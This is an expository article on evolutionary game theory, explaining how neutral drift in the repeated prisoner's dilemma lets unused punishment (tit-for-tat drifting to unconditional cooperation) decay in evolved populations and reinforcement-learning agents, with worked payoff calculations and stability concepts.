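# Neutral drift and the loss of unused punishment in evolved populations and trained agents

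## Cooperation that rests on punishment nobody needs to use

Game theorists, evolutionary biologists and machine-learning researchers all study how self-interested parties come to cooperate when each could gain by exploiting the other. One common answer is that the parties meet repeatedly and punish defection, the refusal to cooperate. Punishment here means any response to defection that lowers the defector's payoff, such as imposing a fine or simply ceasing to cooperate. The prospect of punishment makes defection unprofitable, so when it works well, hardly anyone defects.

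Once everyone cooperates, nobody needs to punish, and individuals who would punish a defector do exactly as well as those who would not. Natural selection, the imitation of successful neighbours and the training of artificial agents all change behaviour according to its payoff. A readiness to punish that no longer affects anyone's payoff may therefore decay, through chance or through a low, steady rate of mutation and error, and the next defectors may meet no resistance. It does not always decay, so anyone looking at a cooperating population, or at a trained agent with a good record, has to work out which case applies.

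### The repeated donation game

The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns a player more in any one round, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the simplest version, the donation game, a cooperator incurs a cost c to give the partner a larger benefit b, while a defector incurs no cost and gives nothing. Two cooperators earn b − c each, two defectors earn 0, and when a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns −c and the defector earns b. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* presents this game, played over many rounds, as the most basic model of reciprocity.

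The running example sets b = 3 and c = 1. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 per round. When a defector faces a cooperator, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. A player always gets exactly 1 more by defecting, so in a single round there is no reason to cooperate.

Repetition can give players a reason to cooperate, provided they do not know which round will be the last. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) explains why. In a known final round, rational players defect because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Cooperating in the round before it therefore earns nothing, so they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

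Modellers avoid this by assuming that after every round, another follows with probability δ, called the continuation probability. The first round is certain, the second happens with probability δ, and the third with probability δ², so the expected number of rounds is 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). The running example uses δ = 0.9, which gives ten expected rounds.

### Three strategies and what they earn

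A strategy for the repeated game is a rule that picks a move after every possible history of play. Three strategies carry most of the argument:

- Tit-for-tat (TFT) cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move.
- Unconditional cooperation (ALLC) cooperates in every round, whatever the partner does.
- Unconditional defection (ALLD) defects in every round, whatever the partner does.

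García and van Veelen write strategies of this sort as three numbers: the probability of cooperating in the first round, the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and the probability of cooperating after the partner defected. TFT is (1, 1, 0), ALLC is (1, 1, 1) and ALLD is (0, 0, 0). TFT and ALLC differ only in the last number, and that number is the readiness to punish. (ALLD has a 0 there as well, but it also defects against partners who cooperate, so it gives nobody a reason to cooperate.)

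Any two players using TFT or ALLC cooperate throughout, and each earns 2 a round for an expected ten rounds, or 20 over the whole game. Against ALLD, TFT loses 1 in the first round and then defects, so it finishes with −1 and ALLD with 3. ALLC cooperates with ALLD in every round, so its expected total is −10 and ALLD's is 30.

| Expected total payoff to | against TFT | against ALLC | against ALLD |
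|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 20 | 20 | −1 |
| ALLC | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| ALLD | 3 | 30 | 0 |

The first column shows why a population of TFT players resists ALLD. A lone defector among them earns 3 per game, where the residents earn 20 from each other. In general, ALLD earns b against TFT, and TFT earns (b − c)/(1 − δ) against itself. TFT does at least as well when

(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, which rearranges to δ ≥ c/b.

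In the running example the threshold is δ = 1/3, or an expected 1.5 rounds, and δ = 0.9 is well above it. *Evolutionary games on graphs* gives a matching condition for TFT and ALLD players who meet for a fixed number of rounds. In donation-game terms, the number of rounds must exceed b/(b − c), which is also 1.5 in this example.

The same threshold applies to a player who defects only once against TFT and then goes back to cooperating. The defection saves c in that round, but TFT withholds b in the next round, if there is one. The player gains 1 now and loses an expected 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 later, so defecting lowers the player's expected payoff whenever δb exceeds c. One round of withdrawn cooperation therefore protects a TFT population, as long as that round is likely enough to take place.

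ALLD is stable too. In a population of defectors, a lone TFT player earns −1 per game while the defectors earn 0 from each other, so selection works against TFT. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, describe this as the basic obstacle to cooperation getting started. With the payoffs above, though, TFT only has to make up more than one player in eighteen to out-earn ALLD in a large population of just these two strategies.

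García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, argue that the three-strategy set is biased because two of its members cooperate and it omits other rules that use only the partner's last move. When they included all such rules, reciprocity still evolved, but they found that the three-strategy model had overstated the level of cooperation, an effect they call modest but noticeable. The small set is therefore more useful for seeing how a mechanism works than for estimating how much cooperation to expect.

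### Selection, mutation and chance

The payoff table gives the payoff to each strategy, and a further model is needed to turn payoffs into changes in a population. The most common one for a finite population is the Moran process, which García and Traulsen describe as follows. The population has a fixed size N. At each step, the process picks one individual to reproduce, with probability proportional to its fitness, which rises with payoff. A usual choice for fitness is exp(βπ), where π is the individual's average payoff against the others and β is the intensity of selection (at β = 0, payoffs make no difference). The offspring copies its parent's strategy with probability 1 − μ and takes a random strategy with probability μ, the mutation rate. It then replaces a randomly chosen individual. The same model describes people or firms copying one another if reproduction is interpreted as being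 imitated.

In a population of TFT players, selection works against ALLD, while chance determines whether ALLC spreads. With N = 20, β = 1 and the running example's payoffs averaged per round (the table's entries divided by ten), one ALLD player among nineteen TFT players averages 0.3, and each TFT player averages about 1.89. Each TFT player is then nearly five times as likely as the defector to be the next parent, so the defector's line will probably die out soon. If a single ALLC player replaces the defector, everybody averages exactly 2 and is equally likely to be the next parent. ALLC is here a neutral mutant, a new strategy that earns exactly what the residents earn.

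Its frequency still changes through neutral drift. Each step adds one individual and removes another at random, so the number of ALLC players rises and falls until, without further mutation, it reaches zero or N. Since all twenty players have the same chance of becoming the ancestor of the whole later population, the ALLC mutant takes over with probability 1/N, here one in twenty. Any single mutant will probably die out, but repeated mutation gives ALLC more chances to take over.

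Models of infinitely large populations leave this wandering out. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Toupo, Rand and Strogatz, 2015) analyses the three strategies with the replicator equation, in which each strategy grows or shrinks according to how its payoff compares with the population average. In the version without mutation, and with nothing deducted from TFT's payoff, defectors almost always die out. The population then settles at a mixture of TFT and ALLC that depends only on where it started. Every such mixture is a resting point, so the population stays where it settles, whereas in a finite population chance moves it from one mixture to another.

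### Learning from reward

Artificial agents can also acquire their behaviour through reinforcement learning. The designer specifies the states an agent can be in, the actions it can take and the rewards for what happens. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. During training, the agent acts partly at random to try alternatives, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions followed by more long-run reward more likely. In the donation game, the state might be the partner's last move, the actions are to cooperate or defect, and the reward is the payoff of the round. Such a policy holds the same information as the three numbers above. García and Traulsen point out that when several agents learn at once, each agent's environment includes the others, so the consequences of an action keep changing as the others' policies change. They add that independently rewarded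 agents have trouble discovering cooperation because defecting brings more reward in the short run.

### What full cooperation leaves untested

Evolution and reinforcement learning both correct a behaviour through the payoffs it brings, and a response to defection brings no payoff while nobody defects. In the earlier example of twenty players, everyone earns 20 per game whether all are TFT, ten are TFT and ten are ALLC, or all are ALLC. In all three populations, "the partner has just defected" is an unreached state, a situation that does not occur under current behaviour, so watching the players cooperate cannot tell the populations apart.

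The two populations have identical records until a defector arrives. When an ALLD player replaces one of the twenty TFT players, it earns 3 per game, while each of the remaining nineteen earns about 18.9. When it replaces one of the twenty ALLC players, it earns 30, while each of the others earns about 18.4. Selection therefore removes the defector from the TFT population but spreads it through the ALLC population.

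So a spotless record of cooperation is compatible with at least three histories, and they call for different evidence and different remedies.

Punishment may have been lost after it was acquired. The population or agent once made defection unprofitable by punishing it, cooperation became general, and the punishment then faded from disuse. The standard example is the drift from TFT to ALLC. García and Traulsen describe it in a stochastic model that adds 1 to every payoff in the running example, which leaves the payoff differences between strategies unchanged. Their simulated population of 20 spends a significant amount of time in fully cooperative mixtures of TFT and ALLC, and ALLD invades when ALLC has become common enough by chance. An earlier sample from such a population would have punished a defector that a later sample would not.

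A cooperative agent that doesn't punish may never have learned to. For example, an agent trained only with TFT partners learns to cooperate because cooperating earns it 20 and constant defection earns it 3. Its partners do the punishing. They never defect first, so the only defections it meets are retaliation for its own slips. If it keeps cooperating after the retaliation, it can expect 20 from the rest of the game, compared with only about 11 if it copies each defection as TFT would, because the two would then take turns defecting. This kind of training leads towards ALLC. The agent would have a good record of cooperation, but no earlier version of it would have been any better at resisting a defector.

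A population may also remain ready to punish defectors when none have appeared, as a population of TFT players does for as long as it stays TFT. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, give some reason to think this happens. Their finite populations cycle from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD, yet the average over time can be concentrated entirely on TFT, even though their model slightly reduces the payoff for TFT and not for ALLC or ALLD. An observer who checked such a population at a random moment would most likely find it able to punish. But the long-run average includes both losses and recoveries of this readiness, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular population cooperating today still has it.

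## Finding the responses that selection does not act on

A strategy for the repeated game is a long list of instructions, one for each possible history of play, and a cooperating population carries out only a few of them. An analyst can find the unused ones by working out how the residents play each other, listing every history that comes up, and marking the instructions for all other histories. If players never make mistakes, any strategy that differs from the residents' only in its unused instructions is a neutral mutant. It makes the same first move as a resident, so the second round begins from a history that also occurs among residents, where it again makes the same move, and so on to the end of the game. Two such mutants also play each other as two residents would, so everybody earns the same.

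In a population of TFT players, nearly all of the strategy's instructions are unused. García and van Veelen define a history as the list of both players' moves so far. Over the first ten rounds, a player could face 349,525 different histories, but most of them require a TFT player to have broken its own rule. Excluding those leaves 1,023, one for each sequence of moves the partner might have made. TFT players who meet each other see only the ten in which both have always cooperated.

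So a strategy is a neutral mutant of TFT if it is "nice", meaning never the first to defect. Bendor and Swistak (1998) make this point in *Evolutionary Equilibria* and add a reason to expect such mutants wherever people learn by imitation. A newcomer copying a successful neighbour sees the neighbour's moves but has to guess the rule behind them. Among cooperators, TFT, ALLC and countless other rules fit these moves, and a wrong guess changes nobody's payoff.

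The search is easier with rules that look only at what both players did in the last round. These rules have five instructions, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of a round. If two players both open with cooperation and always cooperate after mutual cooperation, they cooperate in every round. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) notes that they earn b − c whatever their other three instructions are. Each of those three can be "cooperate" or "defect", which gives eight deterministic rules that produce the same moves when they play one another.

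Four of the eight cooperate after a partner's defection. A player using one of these never defects, so its instructions for what to do after its own defection never apply, and it behaves as ALLC against everyone. The other four are:

- TFT;
- grim, which defects for ever after the partner's first defection;
- win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move if the partner cooperated and switches if the partner defected;
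- a rule that Pal, Lambert and Nowak (2025), in *Stabilizing unconditional cooperation*, call firm-but-fair, which withdraws cooperation for one round and then offers it again.

Tit-for-two-tats (TF2T), which defects only after two defections in a row, needs one more round of memory but is also nice. The next table shows what two intruders, ALLD and suspicious TFT, would earn against each of these rules in the running example (b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.9). Suspicious TFT defects in the first round and then copies its partner.

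| Residents, who earn 20 from each other | ALLD earns | Suspicious TFT earns |
|---|---|---|
| TFT | 3 | 11.1 |
| Grim | 3 | 2.1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 15.8 | 7.7 |
| Firm-but-fair | 15.8 | 11.1 |
| TF2T | 5.7 | 21 |
| ALLC | 30 | 21 |

An intruder has an advantage when it earns more than 20. ALLD has this advantage only against ALLC, but suspicious TFT has it against both ALLC and TF2T. A population can therefore resist one kind of defector but not another, and testing with ALLD alone would miss TF2T's weakness.

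### Two verdicts on tit-for-tat

In 1981 the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton concluded that TFT, once established, resists invasion. Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, gives their condition for a general prisoner's dilemma. Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual defection, T the payoff for defecting against a cooperator and S the payoff for cooperating with a defector. Then δ must be at least as large as both

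(T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S).

In the donation game, both fractions equal c/b, the threshold from the running example. They correspond to two ways of exploiting TFT: defecting in every round, and alternating between defection and cooperation. Checking these two is enough because TFT's next move depends only on its partner's last move, so no other pattern can earn more than the best of these two and steady cooperation. In the running example, alternation earns about 11.1, also well short of 20. Under this definition, a strategy is stable if no single kind of mutant earns more than the residents. ALLC earns exactly 20, the same as the residents, so it does not make TFT unstable.

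Bendor and Swistak recount an objection that Selten and Hammerstein made in 1984. If TF2T enters a population of TFT players, everyone cooperates and scores the same, so nothing drives the newcomer out. TFT therefore fails the stricter test set by the biologist John Maynard Smith, which requires an evolutionarily stable strategy to do strictly better than any rare mutant. García and van Veelen credit Selten and Hammerstein with the general result that no strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma passes this test.

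Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) showed in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that a neutral mutant, which initially changes nobody's payoff, can have an advantage over the residents once a third strategy is present. (A pure strategy leaves nothing to chance.) Their result made the objection harder to dismiss as a technicality and cast doubt on several of Axelrod's claims about how reciprocity evolves.

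In their example, TFT is the resident, TF2T the neutral mutant and suspicious TFT the third strategy. When TFT meets suspicious TFT, each keeps retaliating for the other's last defection, and they take turns defecting for the rest of the game. TFT's payoffs run −1, 3, −1, 3 and so on, for an expected total of

(−1 + 0.9 × 3)/(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 8.9.

TF2T does not retaliate against suspicious TFT's opening defection. Suspicious TFT then copies TF2T's cooperation, and the two cooperate from the second round on. TF2T earns −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17, and suspicious TFT earns 3 + 0.9 × 20 = 21.

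Suppose recurrent mutation keeps suspicious TFT at 1% of the population. TF2T then earns about 0.08 more per game than TFT. This advantage is small relative to a payoff of about 20, but it accumulates. If each strategy's share grows in proportion to its payoff, TF2T needs roughly 1,700 generations to go from 1% of the remaining players to 90%. This spread does not depend on chance, unlike the drift of ALLC in the earlier population of twenty. When TF2T reaches about 90%, suspicious TFT begins to earn more than the residents and can spread without further mutation.

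Cooperation hardly declines at first. With only TF2T and suspicious TFT left, the population settles with one player in eighteen using suspicious TFT, and everyone earns about 19.8. But the population has lost its punishment of isolated defections. A player that alternates between defection and cooperation never defects twice in a row, so TF2T never retaliates, and the alternating player earns about 25.3 against it.

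The example depends on which rare strategy mutation introduces. Against ALLD, TF2T loses 1.9 and TFT loses only 1, so if mutation kept introducing a few ALLD players, selection would favour TFT.

### Why every pure strategy has this weakness

Brembs reports that Boyd and Lorberbaum's proof covers every δ above the smaller of (T − R)/(T − P) and (P − S)/(R − S). In the donation game both equal c/b. So in that game, whenever the future matters enough for TFT to deter defectors, no pure strategy is stable.

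The donation game illustrates the idea. Any pure resident strategy has a fixed first move, so we can choose an outsider that opens with the opposite move. In the second round, a resident facing this outsider is in a state that residents never reach with each other, and its strategy has a fixed response there. A mutant that copies the resident in every reached state but makes the opposite move in this one is neutral among residents. We then choose the outsider's later behaviour so that the mutant does better against it than the resident does.

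If the resident defects in that second round, the mutant cooperates, which lowers its payoff by 1. Suppose the outsider then cooperates forever with a partner that cooperated in the second round and defects forever against one that did not. The mutant keeps cooperating and has an expected payoff of 18 from the later rounds, while the resident's is at most 0. Overall, the mutant earns at least 17 more than the resident, and in general it earns more whenever δb exceeds c.

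If the resident cooperates in the second round, the mutant defects, which saves it 1. If the outsider ignores what its partner does, and the mutant plays from then on as the resident would have, the mutant finishes 1 ahead of the resident, whatever the value of δ.

So there is always some outsider against which the resident's unused response does worse than the mutant's. As long as mutation keeps producing that outsider, and not others that reward the resident's response, the neutral mutant becomes more common. The same reasoning applies to ALLD, because a population of defectors never uses its response to cooperation. A mutant that answers cooperation with cooperation does better when it meets a suitable partner. Brembs reports that Lorberbaum extended the result in 1994 to strategies that choose at random.

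### How both verdicts can be right

For some years, some papers claimed that TFT was evolutionarily stable while others claimed that no strategy was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry credits Bendor and Swistak with resolving the conflict in a series of papers. The two sides had been using different definitions of stability. Kuhn (2019) lists these definitions side by side in *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games*. In the conditions below, V(i, j) is the total payoff that strategy i earns against strategy j, and each condition must hold for every alternative j.

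| Kind of stability | Condition on strategy i | Does TFT meet it in the running example? |
|---|---|---|
| Collective (Axelrod) | V(i, i) ≥ V(j, i) | Yes |
| Evolutionary (Maynard Smith) | V(i, i) > V(j, i), or the two are equal and V(i, j) > V(j, j) | No: TF2T ties on both comparisons |
| Boyd and Lorberbaum's | V(i, i) > V(j, i), or the two are equal and V(i, k) ≥ V(j, k) for every third strategy k | No: with suspicious TFT as k, TFT earns 8.9 and TF2T earns 17 |
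| Neutral (Bendor and Swistak's condition) | V(i, i) > V(j, i), or the two are equal and V(i, j) ≥ V(j, j) | Yes |

Collective stability is the Nash condition of game theory, which means that no player gains by being the only one to switch strategies. It does not depend on what happens when mutants meet each other. The other three conditions use those meetings, or meetings with a third strategy, to break ties.

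Bendor and Swistak distinguish strong stability, in which the residents eliminate every small invasion, from weak stability, in which they survive it. Neutral mutants make strong stability impossible in any repeated game where players see each other's moves perfectly. Weak stability is attainable and, according to the Stanford entry, is equivalent to the neutral condition when strategies grow in proportion to their payoffs. Weak stability covers mixed groups of invaders as well as single types, as long as the group is small enough.

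This is consistent with Boyd and Lorberbaum's result, because their argument depends on suspicious players continuing to enter the population. In the running example, suppose 1% of TF2T and 1% of suspicious TFT enter a TFT population once, with no further mutation. Suspicious TFT earns about 11 while the others earn nearly 20, so it soon dies out. TF2T's share rises from 1% to about 1.02% in the meantime, then stops rising. TFT survives the invasion, as Axelrod and Hamilton's result would suggest, but it does not remove TF2T.

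If the game is likely enough to continue, weakly stable strategies exist for every level of cooperation from none to complete, so weak stability doesn't single out cooperation. Bendor and Swistak (1997), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation*, nevertheless defend part of Axelrod's account, the intuition that retaliatory strategies of conditional cooperation have an advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this advantage as the ability to withstand larger invasions. No population can resist every group as large as itself, but as δ approaches 1, strategies that are nice and always retaliate at once can resist any group up to nearly that size.

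The entry adds that small groups of neutral mutants can still enter a population of this robust kind, one after another, until the original strategy makes up less than half of it. A group of invaders may then overthrow it. Resisting a single large shock therefore does not guarantee that a population will withstand a long series of small changes that selection does not oppose.

### A way out of every equilibrium

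Neutral stability does not determine whether neutral mutants make a population easier to invade. Every mixture of these mutants and the original strategy might resist invasion as well as the original does. Or one mutant might allow invasion by a strategy that could not have invaded without it, which is called an indirect invasion. *Robustness against indirect invasions* (van Veelen, 2012) introduced a further condition that distinguishes these cases.

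In the notation above, j is a neutral mutant of i when V(j, i) = V(i, i) and V(j, j) = V(i, j). A strategy k can invade j when V(k, j) > V(j, j), or when the two are equal and V(k, k) > V(j, k). Strategy i is robust against indirect invasions if it is neutrally stable and no chain of neutral mutants starting from i leads to a strategy that some k can invade. This condition is weaker than evolutionary stability and stronger than neutral stability. TFT fails it because ALLC is a neutral mutant of TFT and ALLD can invade ALLC.

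Other strategies share this weakness with TFT. García and van Veelen proved in *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016) that, when the continuation probability is high enough, no strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is robust against indirect invasions. For any equilibrium, some neutral mutant can drift in and give a second mutant a selective advantage. The result also covers other repeated games in which individual and collective interests conflict.

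Deterministic strategies in the donation game fall into two cases. In the first, the residents cooperate with each other in at least one round. A neutral mutant can then respond to a defection in that round as if its partner had cooperated. Against this neutral mutant, a second mutant that plays like a resident but defects in that round saves the cost c and loses nothing afterwards, so it earns more than the neutral mutant earns against itself.

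If instead the residents never cooperate, the neutral mutant can reward cooperation. García and van Veelen illustrate this with suspicious TFT, which behaves like ALLD among defectors. The invader cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner. In the running example, it loses 1 in the first round against suspicious TFT, but the two cooperate from then on, so it earns 17 in total, while suspicious TFT players earn 0 from each other. In a population of ALLD and suspicious TFT, the invader has the advantage once suspicious TFT makes up a little over a tenth of the players.

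Unused responses can undermine defection as well as cooperation. When nobody cooperates, defectors who would reciprocate cooperation look the same as defectors who would not. *Evolution of Strategies in Repeated Games with Discounting* (van Veelen, 2007) had already described paths towards both more and less cooperation. The theorem therefore predicts movement between equilibria, but it does not imply that cooperation must lose overall.

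### What the theorem assumes

The theorem allows every strategy that assigns a move to every history. Restricting the set of strategies can change which ones are evolutionarily stable. If TFT and ALLD are the only options, both are evolutionarily stable in the running example. Adding ALLC gives TFT a neutral mutant but leaves ALLD evolutionarily stable. If suspicious TFT is also added, ALLD is no longer evolutionarily stable either. The familiar set of TFT, ALLC and ALLD therefore allows a neutral first step away from cooperation but none away from defection, which makes defection look more secure than it is in the full game.

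Some restrictions are reasonable. The Stanford entry gives the case of players with no knowledge of earlier rounds, who can only cooperate or defect unconditionally, and among them ALLD is evolutionarily stable. But the theorem still applies if strategies are only required to run on a computer. García and van Veelen show that simple machines with finitely many internal states can approximate any deterministic strategy as closely as one likes, and their result also holds for finite mixtures of such machines. For a real population, the useful list contains the variants that its members could produce by mutation, imitation or learning, and a path out matters only if every step is on that list.

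The continuation probability matters because an invader of a defecting population loses payoff by cooperating first and has to recover it in later rounds. In the running example, if δ is below 1/4, the invader could not recover that loss even if its partner cooperated in every later round, so ALLD and its neutral mutants would be safe from cooperative invaders.

The unused instructions stay unused because nobody is assumed to err. Pal and colleagues consider players in an endless game who occasionally make the wrong move. Two TFT players then spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes of a round, however rare the errors are. They therefore use every response, and TFT and ALLC no longer earn the same. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that, with errors, a pure strategy can even be evolutionarily stable if it is the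 best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves.

Even where all the assumptions hold, the theorem establishes only that a path out exists, not how long a population takes to find it. The number of invaders needed to overthrow a strategy is a poor substitute for an estimate of that time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with the payoffs common in this literature, a group of ALLD players making up just over 10% of the population can overturn win-stay, lose-shift. Yet in well-known simulations by Nowak and Sigmund, strategies close to win-stay, lose-shift prevailed far more often than those close to TFT. Those simulations included errors and a vast number of successive mutants, so they don't contradict the stability results, but one would not have predicted their outcome from those results.

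Mutation can also promote cooperation. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) finds this effect in the infinitely repeated game. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* finds that mutation helps evolution reach cooperative equilibria and makes those equilibria more robust against neutral invasions.

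## Working out when drift lets defectors back in

A path out of cooperation always exists when games are long enough, but a population may take a long time to follow it. Simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of this time for the path from TFT through ALLC to ALLD. In the running example, defectors can get back in once ALLC makes up about 63% of the population. With 100 players and one ALLC mutant every ten generations, ALLC drifts to that share about once every 630 generations.

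### The share of ALLC that makes defection pay

Suppose a share x of a large population plays ALLC, everyone else plays TFT, and a single ALLD player arrives. The defector earns 30 from each ALLC player it meets and 3 from each TFT player, so it averages 3 + 27x per game. The residents earn 20, so the defector does better than they do when x exceeds 17/27, or about 0.63.

In general, ALLD does better than the residents when

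b(1 − x) + bx/(1 − δ) > (b − c)/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives the threshold

x* = 1 − c/(bδ).

The formula is easier to remember as a threshold on the share of punishers, who play TFT. A player who defects saves c now but loses b in the next round if there is one and the partner plays TFT, an expected loss of (1 − x)δb. A player therefore gains by defecting when TFT's share falls below c/(bδ), which is 37% here. The same condition applies to a player who defects once and then goes back to cooperating.

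| Benefit-to-cost ratio b/c | x* when δ = 0.5 | x* when δ = 0.9 | x* when δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Longer games raise x*, but only toward a limit of 1 − c/b as δ approaches 1. With b = 3 and c = 1, no amount of repetition protects a population that is more than two-thirds ALLC.

### How long drift takes to get there

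In a population of 100, the threshold is 63 ALLC players. If the population starts with 99 TFT players and one ALLC mutant, everyone earns the same, so the number of ALLC players is always as likely to rise by one as to fall by one, and its expected value stays at 1. The number eventually reaches either 0 or 63. If p is the probability that it reaches 63 first, its expected value at that point is 63p, so 63p = 1 and p = 1/63.

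Now suppose that one birth in 1,000 produces an ALLC mutant. A generation is 100 births, so a mutant appears every ten generations on average. It takes an average of 63 mutants, or 630 generations, to get one whose line reaches the required 63 members. Most lines die out within a few generations, but one that reaches 63 takes about 40 generations to get there.

Population size cancels out of this estimate because a population ten times larger has ten times as far to drift but also produces ten times as many mutants. If u is the probability that a birth produces an ALLC mutant, the average wait is about x*/u generations, here 0.63/0.001 = 630. This estimate only holds while mutants are rare. In a very large population with the same u, the balance between mutations in each direction matters more than chance.

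The estimate is probably too short. It ignores that some ALLC players will have TFT offspring, and it assumes that no defectors turn up during the wait. Selection removes a defector who arrives early, but while it lasts, each ALLC partner loses 10 per game and each TFT partner loses only 1 (relative to earning nothing), so selection briefly favours TFT.

### An invasion can stop short of a takeover

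When ALLC makes up more than 63% of the population, a defector earns more than the residents, so defectors tend to spread. But ALLD spreads by exploiting ALLC, which changes the mixture that made defection profitable. Whether ALLD takes over depends on how many TFT players are left.

Let y be TFT's share of a large population and z be ALLD's. Subtracting the population's average payoff from TFT's payoff in the running example leaves

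z(18y − 1).

So whenever defectors are present, TFT becomes more common if more than one player in eighteen uses it, however many use ALLC. TFT needs the same share to out-earn ALLD when only those two strategies are present. ALLC players do so badly against defectors that they pull the average payoff below TFT's.

For example, suppose drift has produced a population with 80% ALLC and 20% TFT, and a few defectors enter. If each strategy grows in proportion to its payoff, ALLD rises to about 30% of the population and then dies out, leaving about 69% TFT and 31% ALLC. The outbreak reduces cooperation while it lasts, but it also restores the population's readiness to punish.

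ALLD takes over completely only if TFT starts below one in eighteen, which in a population of 100 means at least 95 ALLC players. By the same reasoning as before, drift takes 95 mutants on average to reach that point, or 950 generations. In a population this small, chance could also eliminate the TFT players during an outbreak they would normally win. So 630 generations is an estimate of when defectors can first gain ground, and a lasting collapse probably takes longer.

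### How the population divides its time

Imhof and colleagues (2005) studied the whole cycle, including the return from defection to cooperation. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (Bladon, Galla and McKane, 2010) uses the same set-up and describes it in detail. Players meet for ten rounds. In each round, a player scores 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0.1 for cooperating with a defector. A "complexity cost" for keeping track of the partner's last move lowers TFT's payoff. Without this cost, ALLD could invade at 44% ALLC, a lower threshold than in the running example.

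Because of TFT's cost, ALLC earns more than TFT when everyone cooperates. ALLD is then the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that it is the only one of the three strategies that does better against itself than either of the others does against it. Even so, the population keeps cycling through all three strategies rather than settling at ALLD, and it can spend nearly all of its time at TFT.

The time spent at each stage depends on how hard it is to leave. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) describes the standard way to calculate this when mutations are rare. Nearly everyone uses the same strategy most of the time, because each mutant's line either takes over or dies out before the next mutant appears. The payoffs determine the probability of each possible takeover, and these probabilities determine how often the population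 uses each strategy in the long run.

The table applies the method to the running example, with no complexity cost, 100 players, selection intensity β = 1 and payoffs averaged per round. Each mutant is equally likely to use either of the other two strategies.

| Residents | Mutant that can replace them | Chance that one such mutant takes over | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | TFT | 4.7% | 17% |
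| TFT | ALLC | 1% | 82% |
| ALLC | ALLD | 64% | 1% |

(A TFT mutant can also replace ALLC by drift, with a chance of 1%.)

A TFT population lasts because the only mutant with a realistic chance of replacing it has no advantage and can spread only by chance. ALLC populations end quickly because most ALLD mutants take over. ALLD populations fall in between because a lone TFT player does slightly worse than the defectors around it, but a few TFT players do better, and chance produces a few fairly often in a population of 100.

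Imhof and colleagues show that a population can spend most of its time playing TFT, but one would need to know the costs and the population size before expecting this elsewhere. If a complexity cost for remembering the partner's move lowers TFT's payoff by 0.1 per round, a twentieth of what it earns from mutual cooperation, TFT's share of the time drops from 82% to about 14%, and ALLD's rises to about 83%. ALLC now replaces TFT by selection, and TFT has more trouble getting started among defectors. With 1,000 players and no complexity cost, TFT and ALLD each get about half of the time, because a TFT mutant's line has to grow to more than fifty players before it has an advantage.

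*Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (2025) applies a version of this method, under the name of the Imhof-Nowak-Fudenberg process, and measures cooperation by averaging over the resulting sequence of uniform populations. The method's main limitation here is that it allows at most two strategies at once. ALLC has to replace TFT completely before a defector can appear, so the method leaves out the mixed populations in which defectors spread and then decline. These mixtures do occur in the process that García and Traulsen simulated.

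Where TFT is not penalized for complexity, drift ends its dominance. Crowley and Sargent (1996), in *Whence tit-for-tat?*, emphasize the opposite effect, identifying drift among strategies that behave alike as the main cause of TFT's dominance. They simulated strategies made up of two interacting rules and found that no strategy was evolutionarily stable, but that TFT could dominate for a while, especially in larger populations and with longer interactions.

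The two accounts are compatible, because drift can also let reciprocators build up among defectors, as in the earlier example of suspicious TFT. Crowley and Sargent also suggest that TFT is more likely to matter in nature where defectors appear moderately often. That fits the outbreak calculated above, in which a few defectors removed most of the ALLC players and left TFT in the majority.

### Rare mistakes turn the drift into selection

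So far, we have assumed that players never defect by accident. When they do, TFT and ALLC no longer earn equal payoffs, because two TFT players can spend a long time retaliating against each other for a single mistake.

Baek and colleagues calculated the effect in an endlessly repeated game with 100 players who each make the wrong move 1% of the time. Selection favours an ALLC mutant in a TFT population because ALLC avoids these vendettas. A TFT mutant in an ALLD population takes over with a probability of 1.3%, only slightly higher than the 1% for a neutral mutant. The population follows the familiar cycle but spends 61.9% of its time at ALLD. Their model also includes a strategy that does the opposite of TFT, which adds a longer version of the cycle and otherwise changes little.

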